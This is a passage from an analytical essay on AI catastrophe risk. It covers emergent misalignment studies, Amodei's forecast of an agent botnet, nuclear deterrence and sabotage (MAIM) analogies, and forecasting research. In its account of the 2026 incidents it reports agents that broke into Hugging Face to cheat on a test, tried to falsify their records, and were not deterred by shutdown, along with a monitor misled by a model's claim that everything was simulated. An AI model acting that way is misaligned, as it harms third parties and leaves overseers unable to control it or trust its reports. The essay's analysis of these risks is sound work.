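Later studies found the effect in other models and with other training data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B, a freely available model, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to about 41%. Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the rate to between 21% and 24%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules but found none that taught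 the narrow task equally well with clearly less harm to the model's wider behaviour.

These rates don't measure how often a commercial model will misbehave, because the researchers deliberately trained on bad examples and the results vary a lot with the questions. Betley and colleagues saw far fewer misaligned answers on a broader set of questions. A model that gives a sinister answer also may not act on it. The agents in July were in some ways the reverse. They did real damage, but some of them were still reluctant to deceive a stranger, and there was no sign that they aimed to enslave anybody.

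Emergent misalignment suggests a way for misuse to cause loss of control. A criminal could retrain a freely available model to write malicious software and unintentionally make it behave badly in other ways. He might then be running an agent that nobody, including him, could trust. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic traced its incidents to anything like this, so for now it is a possibility suggested by laboratory results.

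### Amodei's forecast

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) argues that the July incident could have been catastrophic if the agents had been equally misaligned but more capable. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months (by March to September 2027), such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

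Henderson and colleagues' figures imply that a cyber event costing $200 billion would happen about once every two centuries. Amodei thinks one might be possible within a year. He could be right, because their data ended before capable agents existed, but his forecast then depends on an argument about what has changed since. Its main premises are that misalignment will persist, capability will keep growing, and defences won't keep up.

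The evidence on the first premise is mixed. Anthropic's newer models did better in its simulation, and OpenAI has shut down the model that led the attack. But Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave, and OpenAI's worst-behaved model was one the public never used. A company could make its products much safer and still have a dangerous prototype in its laboratory.

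The second premise is the best supported. If METR's time horizons kept growing at their recent pace, they would roughly triple in six months, Amodei's shortest estimate. But nobody knows how capable a swarm would have to be to take over the internet. It would have to break into an enormous variety of systems and keep control while their owners tried to remove it, and METR's tasks don't measure that ability.

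Critics mostly attack the third premise. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) complains that such forecasts assume people will be powerless to intervene, and notes that most large companies and financial institutions keep offline backups. He adds that in 2019 Amodei was among the OpenAI researchers who thought GPT-2, primitive by current standards, was too dangerous to release. This is a reason to be wary of Amodei's judgement, but it doesn't show which premise is wrong. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that other experts also doubt such a botnet is feasible.

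Fast, self-spreading attacks are much older than AI agents. According to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), the Morris worm infected 10% of the internet within a day in 1988, and in 2003 SQL Slammer reached almost every vulnerable computer in under ten minutes. The internet survived both, and MalwareTech argues that the defences against such attacks are familiar and don't require AI. But SQL Slammer could only infect machines with one particular flaw, and stopped spreading when it ran out of them. The agents in July found several previously unknown flaws, and a swarm that kept finding new ones would be much harder to contain.

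A swarm would also need computers to run on. The July agents used OpenAI's, and the attack slowed when many of them stopped at once for reasons that remain unclear. To survive being switched off, a swarm would have to copy its own model to other powerful machines or leave behind simpler software that could work without it. Leaving behind simpler software seems easier. Emotet, a criminal botnet without advanced AI, had infected 1.6 million systems by the time the authorities took it down in 2021, though that is still a tiny part of the internet.

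Other critics say the July agents never went rogue. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), the computer scientist Vishal Misra said that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the sandboxes' security was extremely lax. OpenAI's account partly supports him, since training had rewarded similar behaviour. But OpenAI didn't intend to train its agents to attack Hugging Face, and misalignment means a gap between what developers intend and what training produces. Sharp doubts that agents will ever have malicious designs of their own, but the attack on Hugging Face suggests that agents can carry out attacks without them.

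Suppose someone gives the first premise a 50% chance, the second an 80% chance if the first is true, and the third a 20% chance if both are true. The chance that all three are true is then 8%. The forecast would probably be wrong, but an 8% chance of losing $200 billion is an expected loss of $16 billion. Amodei presents the forecast as a worry, not as the most likely outcome, so to disagree with him a critic would have to show that the chance is very small, not just that the forecast will probably not come true.

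Amodei proposes slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety research can catch up, starting by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Franzen reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to admit such evaluators.

### Learning from bacteria

Some researchers wanted to pause AI development in 2023. Amodei thinks that would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He says studying them to learn about misalignment risks would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

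As Steinhardt pointed out, molecular biologists learned a great deal about human cells from bacteria, but nothing about jealousy or ambition. Similarly, researchers could learn from a 2023 chatbot how people would use AI to write fraudulent emails, but not how 1,200 agents would behave after discovering one another. Emergent misalignment is a partial exception, since researchers first saw it in a model released in 2024. On the whole, though, Amodei's comparison is a reason to give the incidents of 2026 more weight than the much longer record of earlier misuse when judging the risk of loss of control.

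The same comparison raises a doubt about present research. If three years were enough to make the old models uninformative, another three might make today's uninformative too. Amodei could reply that the important change was from systems that only answered questions to systems that pursue goals over days, and that this change happens only once. That is plausible, but the agents of 2026 mostly wrote down what they were doing. Researchers who learn to catch agents by reading their reasoning may have little evidence to work with if later agents stop writing it down.

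### What carries over from human attackers

Almost all the skills agents use in attacks that no human ordered would also be useful to human attackers. An agent that can break into a company to cheat on a test can do it for an extortion gang, and OpenAI expects attackers to copy the way its agents worked together. Each kind of attack, ordered or not, is therefore evidence of what agents could do in the other. The lone activist's campaign showed how much agents could do with little supervision, and the July attack showed that they could do it without any supervision.

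Human attackers and uncontrolled agents also exploit many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic's models mostly used basic techniques against poorly protected systems that any competent criminal could have broken into. Hugging Face replaced its passwords and keys before it knew who the intruder was, and this worked as well against agents as it would have against people. Data theft can also do the same damage whether a person or an agent commits it.

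The motives of criminals and AI agents are much less alike. Criminals choose victims who have money or valuable secrets, so a company can estimate its risk from what a thief would want. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about a test. Mythos 5 reached the security company with no information that the company existed. Nobody could have predicted either victim from the record of human misuse, and that record may be a poor guide to whom an uncontrolled agent would attack next.

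Threats also work differently on AI agents. The July agents expected to be disqualified if the checker caught them cheating, but many tried to falsify their records instead of stopping. Some agreed to end their own runs to gather information for the others, so the prospect of being switched off didn't reliably deter them. Fines and lawsuits could still influence the companies that run such agents.

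Some safeguards against misuse don't help when no person is misusing the model. Banning accounts and checking customers' identities can't stop an attack that comes from a company's own test. Anthropic found that its Fable 5 model's filters on dangerous requests would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July if they had been on, but companies turn such filters off to find out how dangerous a model is. Isolation and monitoring matter more in these cases, and the monitors must not be misled by a model's justifications for its actions. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

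In one respect, uncontrolled agents were easier to stop than criminals, because OpenAI owned the computers its agents ran on and could shut them down as soon as it understood what was happening. Nobody can do that to a gang running a freely available model on its own machines. The advantage lasts only while the agents stay on their developer's computers and someone there is paying attention.

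## What nuclear weapons and deterrence show

People who warn about AI often compare it to nuclear weapons, as the 2023 statement on extinction did. Some of them want to know whether people could have predicted nuclear war from earlier bombing, because present misuse might similarly help predict an AI catastrophe. Others hope that the fear of retaliation, which seems to have kept nuclear states from attacking each other, will also restrain whoever has advanced AI, and history could support either idea without supporting the other.

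### From Tokyo to Hiroshima

On the night of 9 March 1945, American bombers set fire to Tokyo in what was probably the deadliest conventional air raid in history. Five months later, a single bomber destroyed most of Hiroshima.

| | Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | About 80,000 to 100,000 | About 70,000 to 80,000 at first, and perhaps 140,000 by the end of the year |
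| Aircraft over the target | 279 | 3, one of which carried the bomb |
| Bombs | About 1,665 tons of firebombs | One, as powerful as about 15,000 tons of TNT |
| Area destroyed | About 16 square miles | Between 4 and 5 square miles |

The US Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study of the war's air campaigns, estimated that 220 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs could have done the same damage to Hiroshima as the atomic bomb. Hiroshima's death toll would therefore hardly have stood out among those of other air raids, but the attack took far less effort. The one bomber that attacked Hiroshima killed tens of thousands of people, while each bomber over Tokyo accounted for at most about 360 deaths.

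The saving came only after an enormous investment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 0.4% of American GDP. After bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the United States had almost no bombs left. But once the factories existed, each further bomb was much easier to make, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

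Extrapolating from earlier air raids had already misled people in the other direction. In 1937, British planners used casualty figures from German raids in the First World War to predict that bombing would kill 600,000 people in the first two months of a new war. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in all of the Second World War.

People foresaw nuclear weapons by reasoning from physics. In 1933, the leading physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine", and according to Hendrycks and colleagues, Leo Szilard sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the next day. Before the first test, physicists could calculate that the bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. AI researchers have no theory that would allow a similar calculation for a superintelligence.

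If the same is true of AI, the number of victims could stay flat while the danger grew. Researchers would learn more by tracking how much effort an attacker needs to do a given amount of harm.

### Whether the bomb changed strategy

By 1946, the American strategist Bernard Brodie had recognised that the fall in the effort needed to kill mattered more than the death toll. He wrote that year that armed forces had existed mainly to win wars, but that "from now on" their chief purpose "must be to avert them", as quoted by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy.

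Brodie's argument was partly about defence. On one day in August 1944, the British stopped 97 of the 101 V-1 flying bombs that Germany sent towards London. This was a success because a V-1 that reached the city killed only two or three people on average. If the other four had been atomic bombs, the same rate of interception would have been disastrous. Brodie also thought that having a larger arsenal than the enemy would become much less of an advantage. If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy a country, a side with 6,000 would not be much better off than a side with 2,000.

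Defenders against ordinary bombers could also win by attrition, because the attackers had to keep coming back, whereas an atomic bomber needs to get through only once. A conventional air force that lost a tenth of its bombers on every raid and couldn't replace them would have fewer than half left after seven.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people had always been able to massacre a defenceless population, even with ice picks, but they normally had to defeat the enemy's army first. With nuclear weapons, a government could destroy the enemy's cities within hours without winning a battle, and could threaten to do so to get its way. The political scientist Robert Jervis added in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that once each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, neither could protect itself by being stronger,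 so both had good reason to avoid war and serious crises.

Others thought an atomic bomb was mostly a bigger bomb. The British physicist Patrick Blackett argued in 1948 that Germany had withstood years of heavy bombing, and that it would take hundreds of atomic bombs to do as much damage. In 1955, President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". The political scientist John Mueller later argued that nuclear weapons were largely irrelevant to the peace between the superpowers, because the prospect of another war like the Second World War was frightening enough to deter them. He wrote that few people would jump from a fifth-floor window, so it makes little difference if the window is on the fiftieth floor.

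Blackett's view was reasonable when the United States had only a few dozen bombs, but much less so after 1954, when the Americans tested a hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The change took years and depended on the number of bombs, their power and the ability to strike back. Mueller may still be right that leaders would have avoided another world war anyway. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press showed that nuclear states went on competing for military advantage, which they had little reason to do if Jervis was right and they understood their situation. But these are objections to claims about how leaders behaved, and neither shows that the old defences would still work.

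Nuclear war differs in kind from earlier bombing in the defences it needs, but not in its cause, since governments would still be attacking each other. A defence that stops 96% of attacks may be excellent against conventional bombs but inadequate when each attack that gets through can destroy a city. AI misuse could change in the same way. A bank that blocks 96% of fraudulent payments can afford to refund the rest, but a supplier of synthetic DNA that caught 96% of the people trying to start a plague would still have failed. Bostrom's "easy nukes" are the extreme case, because an attacker could destroy a city without needing expensive factories.

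### What deterrence needs

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than they would gain from it. It works best when there are few possible attackers, victims can tell who attacked them, the attackers have something to lose, and the threat of retaliation is credible. Each side also needs to know roughly what the other can do, or it may misjudge the risk.

Suppose a government values a successful attack at 10 units and would lose 100 if the victim retaliated. If there is a 90% chance that the victim identifies the attacker and an 80% chance that it then retaliates, the expected loss is 72, so attacking makes no sense. If those chances are only 20% and 30%, the expected loss falls to 6 and the attack looks worthwhile.

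| Possible attacker | How many there are | Can victims identify it? | Does it have something to lose? | Is retaliation credible? | Are its capabilities visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Few at the forefront of AI | Often, but not always quickly | Yes | For very large attacks | Partly |
| Small group | Many | Sometimes | Usually | Less so if a state shelters it | Rarely |
| Lone attacker | Potentially a great many | Sometimes only after years | Not always | Little use if the attacker is ready to die | Almost never |
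| AI system | One system may run as thousands of copies | Hard if nobody knows whose it is | Unknown | Weak | Tests can mislead |

States come closest to meeting the conditions for deterrence. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power needed to build advanced AI. But companies developed 51 notable models in 2023 and governments only two, so a government may have to restrain firms it doesn't run. There is also no clear line between civilian and military AI, whereas a nuclear power station can run without the processes needed to make a bomb.

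Nuclear deterrence has not always prevented smaller attacks. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons and Argentina did not. Similarly, state-backed groups used AI to spy on other governments in 2025 and 2026, presumably expecting that nobody would start a war over it. Their spying is therefore weak evidence about whether those states would use AI to shut down a rival's power grid. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and that no cyberattack has taken down the American grid. Deterrence may be the reason, or perhaps no state capable of such an attack has wanted to carry one out.

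Small groups and individuals are harder to deter. Extortion gangs want to stay rich and out of prison, but many operate from countries that won't hand them over. The FBI took almost seven years to conclude that Bruce Ivins had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and he died before prosecutors could charge him. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands instead of relying on deterrence. Governments would track advanced chips, as they already track enriched uranium, and protect the files that contain trained models. Klyman and Piliero doubt that this will work for long, because a model is easy to copy once somebody has released it. A government could still deter attacks indirectly by threatening states that shelter the attackers.

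The hardest question to answer is whether anyone could deter an AI system. The threat of being switched off didn't reliably deter the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and a system that expected people to shut it down would also have a reason to hide or attack first.

The threat to shut down an escaped AI system may not be credible. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the US could cut off such a system's electricity quickly within the law. Officials might not know where the system was running, and in two recent events backup power kept data centres going after they lost their connection to the grid. If the company didn't act voluntarily, the government's realistic option would be to go to court.

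Attribution was also a problem in July 2026, when OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents. If the victim had been a military network during a crisis, its government might have blamed another country in the meantime.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known attempt to apply deterrence to advanced AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed it in 2025. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being struck first.

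The argument begins with a state that tries to build superintelligence before anyone else, probably by letting AI systems take over AI research. If it succeeds, it might invent weapons that make its rivals' nuclear forces useless. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. Either outcome gives rivals a reason to stop the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival could stop a state from building AI that would let it dominate others. The rival would probably begin with espionage and secret sabotage, then turn to open cyberattacks, and might finally bomb the data centres or threaten something else the state values. The state could put its data centres underground, but that could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the project before it was finished. No state would seriously try to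 dominate the others, because each would expect them to sabotage the attempt. The resulting stand-off would slow the race and give researchers more time to make AI safe.

They claim that this is already roughly the situation, but that it needs care to remain stable. States, they say, should tell each other what they would attack and in what order, keep large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody destroys a harmless commercial service by mistake. States should also avoid fortifying their data centres. The model for this is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their own missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

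MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after a state has used its weapons, while MAIM threatens action before a state has finished building advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and say a closer parallel is the American effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. So even if deterrence has prevented nuclear war since 1945, that only indirectly supports MAIM.

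The history of attacks on nuclear programmes is a closer test, and it is not encouraging. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but nobody has done this to a great power. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both got the bomb. Defenders of Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that the bomb never let one country dominate all the others, so leaders might take bigger risks to stop a superintelligence.

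### Whether threats of sabotage would work

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. They think AI clearly lacks four of them: an obvious line that an enemy must not cross, an attack the victim can see coming, certainty about who attacked, and rules that both sides understand. They are unsure about the other three, which are whether a victim could still strike back, whether its strike would succeed, and whether people would keep control of their own weapons.

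Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't require certainty about the attacker. A government may hold back because it fears sabotage, even if it would never find out who was responsible. They are right, but attribution also affects what happens after an attack. If American investigators blamed China for sabotage that Russia had carried out, the United States might retaliate against the wrong country.

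Secrecy is a more serious problem. In 1949, American and British weather planes with paper filters collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test. Some senior American officials still refused to believe that the Soviets had a bomb. The Modern War Institute doubts that anything like those filters will reveal the first superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two governments could each think they were ahead and go to war expecting to win.

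Inspections would help, but they can give away secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. Daley thinks the United States and China might agree to warn each other about very large training runs, if neither expected a short lead to become permanent. But the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring if it thought its lead could make it permanently dominant, which is the danger MAIM is meant to address.

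A rival also has no obvious moment to attack, because a country could expand its computing power in steps too small to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the line. They argue that vague threats can deter too, since nobody has tested exactly how large a cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response. Critics say that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years. Even if they are right about the speed, the line is blurry. Rendall and colleagues think that AI coding agents may already have begun to automate AI research, so a rival would have to decide how much automation was too much.

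Even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100 units, the project costs 10, and the state has a 20% chance of avoiding sabotage. Trying is still worth 10 units on average. To make it not worth trying, rivals would have to threaten an extra loss of more than 12.5 units on top of the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would at least slow the project and force the state to spend money on protection, and that resisting every warning would reveal the state's intentions.

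A harsher threat also makes war more likely. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotaging an American project is more dangerous than letting it continue. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that some important decision-maker may never have understood the arrangement, and that progress in chips and software would probably make it temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja think a race would create most of these dangers anyway. They are probably right, but this doesn't show that threats of sabotage would reduce those dangers.

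Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* puts rough numbers on the argument. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The figures are guesses, but the idea deserves attention even from people who doubt it, because a one-in-four chance of a delay is significant, and so is the chance of war if the United States doesn't back down.

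### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Georgia Tech describes this as the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. The damage interrupted banking and payments, as Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune.

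The strikes support the claim that data centres are easy to hit, but they are much weaker evidence that hitting data centres deters anyone. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran wanted to make people hesitate about building AI infrastructure in the Gulf, but failed. Iran was also already at war, so we can learn little from the strikes about whether a state at peace would risk starting one. And the targets were commercial cloud facilities in countries without nuclear weapons, not a nuclear power's attempt to build superintelligence.

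The idea has nonetheless entered the American policy debate. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report that called for the United States to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development. If both countries openly prepare to sabotage each other's AI, their threats become more credible. But each may also see the other's preparations as a reason to act first, particularly if neither can tell how advanced the other's AI is.

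### Decades without nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. By the same arithmetic as for the years without an AI catastrophe, this record can't rule out a 3% yearly risk of nuclear use, so it doesn't prove that deterrence works, although it is often treated as proof.

Several near misses suggest that luck helped prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships were trying to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. According to one officer on board, the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. Other accounts dispute how close the captain came to firing. In 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise into them. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer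 on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly called it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

Suppose there were ten such near misses, each with an independent 10% chance of leading to nuclear war. The chance of avoiding war in all ten would be about 35%, so avoiding it would not be very surprising. If each had a 30% chance, the chance of avoiding war would be less than 3%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore good evidence that the typical near miss carried less than a 30% risk, but the world may still have been very lucky.

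Deterrence also isn't the only explanation for the restraint. The United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, even though North Vietnam had none to retaliate with. Fear of the Soviet Union may have contributed, but the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral taboo had also developed. If she is right, the world was protected partly by a shared revulsion that took years to form and drew on the example of Hiroshima, and there is no comparable example for AI.

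Deterrence did not resolve the false alarms either. In 1983 the danger was that the Soviet Union would retaliate for an attack that had never happened, so a more credible threat of retaliation wouldn't have helped. Petrov helped prevent this by judging the alarm to be false. Parke (2023) worries that applying AI to nuclear weapons makes it more likely that nobody will stop the next mistaken launch.

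*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a milder mistake of this sort, made in the spring of 2026 during the war with Iran. An American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, but the analyst who prepared the report with AI had misidentified the cargo. American forces prepared to intercept the ship but never boarded it. The account comes from four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes.

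In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) argues that the incident could have led to human extinction and deserved more attention than speculation about rogue machines. Extinction would have required a long series of further mistakes, since a boarding is still far from a nuclear war. But he is right that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. The analyst meant no harm and the AI system wasn't acting by itself, so the incident was neither misuse nor loss of control, and a list of deliberate attacks would leave it out.

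More advanced AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, which would let one country destroy another's nuclear forces in a surprise attack. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. The Modern War Institute expects AI to help those who hide weapons as well as those who search for them, for example with better decoys. But even if those fears are wrong, a government that thinks it is about to lose its ability to retaliate may launch early or hand the decision to a machine.

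### Nuclear winter as the better comparison

In *Today’s AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack of Stanford University argue that AI is more like nuclear winter than the sudden blast of a nuclear war that people compare it to. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, crops would fail, and people far from the fighting would starve. They think disinformation and fake media spread damage through connected systems in a similar way, by making people distrust each other and weakening democracy.

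The indirect effects of nuclear war could be far worse than the direct ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why a nuclear weapons ban would threaten, not save, humanity* (2024) cites a 2022 study, which estimated that food shortages after a war between the United States and Russia could kill over five billion people. Its estimate of direct deaths was about 360 million.

Scientists didn't describe nuclear winter until the early 1980s, almost 40 years after Hiroshima. By then they had studied two destroyed cities and hundreds of test explosions, but no single explosion could have shown what the smoke from hundreds of burning cities would do. The record of AI misuse may have the same weakness. A researcher could study every known case of fraud and propaganda and still not learn what would happen if such cases became common enough to change how a whole society works.

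The comparison is less helpful for estimating how likely that is. Climate scientists can model how smoke spreads and how much sunlight it blocks, but they still haven't settled whether a limited nuclear war could stay below the threshold for nuclear winter, a question the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) put to experts in May. Nobody has a comparable model of trust. The analogy also can't rule out a sudden AI catastrophe, because Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack wrote before agents were breaking into companies by themselves, and an engineered plague would still be sudden.

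If AI misuse can do serious damage slowly, deterrence would do little to prevent it. A nuclear winter would start with a decision to launch, so deterring the launch also prevents the winter. Society-wide distrust would come from millions of scams, fake videos and propaganda posts, most of them too small for anyone to retaliate against. Governments would have to reduce the number of these harms or repair the damage, as they do with pollution.

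## Which near-term events would change forecasters' estimates

Researchers can ask forecasters which future events would change their minds, rather than argue about what past misuse proves. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, did this in two studies between 2022 and 2023. Both are dated, since they ended before AI agents were breaking into companies by themselves, but they record what people on each side said they would accept as evidence.

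### Value of information

The value of information is how much someone expects the answer to a question to change their forecast. For example, someone might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and think a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happened, they would raise their forecast by 20 percentage points to 30%, and if it didn't, they would lower it by 5 points to 5%. The average shift would be 8 points. A second event might be 95% likely but raise the forecast only to 10.2% if it happened and lower it to 6.2% if it didn't, for an average shift of about 0.4 points.

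In both cases the possible later forecasts, weighted by their chances, average to the original 10%. They have to, because someone who expected to be at 15% next year whatever happened should move to 15% now. For the same reason, a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will end up above 1%.

A likelihood ratio shows how far an observation should move a forecast, but the value of information also depends on how likely that observation is. A shocking event that almost nobody expects therefore has a low value, and so does a near-certainty such as another year of AI-assisted fraud.

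The institute used a logarithmic version of the measure, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The uncertainty in a forecast *p* is *H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If an event has probability *q*, and the forecast would become *p*₁ if it happened and *p*₀ if it didn't, the value of knowing whether it will happen is *H*(*p*) − *qH*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*)*H*(*p*₀). The institute gives this value as a percentage of *H*(*p*), the value of knowing whether the catastrophe itself will happen, which would remove all the uncertainty. The first event above scores about 14% and the second about 0.15%.

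### The conditional trees study

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the first study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Each interviewee named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecasts.

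| Question | Average score (% of maximum) |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life ("administrative disempowerment") | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI | 1.68% |
| A developer has to disable an AI system that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
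| Best of ten popular questions from public forecasting sites | 0.28% |

Administrative disempowerment would include AI systems in some country preventing at least 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election, or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months.

Even the best question left about 94% of the uncertainty, on average. The popular questions were far less informative, although the sites that host them choose questions for general interest, not for what they reveal about extinction. One of the ten, about a famous bet on whether a computer would pass a version of the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass as human), scored 0.27%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

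The superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harms. The experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI, though they also found some concrete harms informative. With so few participants, this is weak evidence of a general difference. All the experts were also very worried about AI, and all the superforecasters were fairly sceptical, so the study can't show whether the difference came from their training or from their opinions.

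### Two groups that barely converged

The second study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, examined why careful people disagree so much. In April and May 2023, 22 people took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were researchers worried about AI. They read background material, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

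During the study, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could state the other's best arguments quite accurately, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. The gap also doesn't depend mainly on whether a few people would survive, since the medians were still 1% and 32% when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years.

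The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with one pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a worried participant at 22.9%, who were 22.7 points apart. They expected the answer to close 1.2 points of the gap. (That figure comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement. Averaging the gaps directly gives about 1 point.)

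If METR found these abilities, the worried participant's estimate would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic's only to 0.22%, leaving them further apart than before. If METR didn't find them, the worried participant's estimate would fall to 19.4%. All of the expected convergence comes from this second case, which both thought more likely. This sceptic's estimate would change unusually little. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

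One reader of the institute's summary thought the result counted heavily against the worried group. Complicated arguments about the future have a poor record, he argued, and one that fails to persuade people chosen for their good predictions is probably not strong enough to overcome that record. This is a reasonable starting point, but superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political questions that were settled within two years, and nobody has shown that anyone can forecast technology well over 75 years.

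### What would move each group

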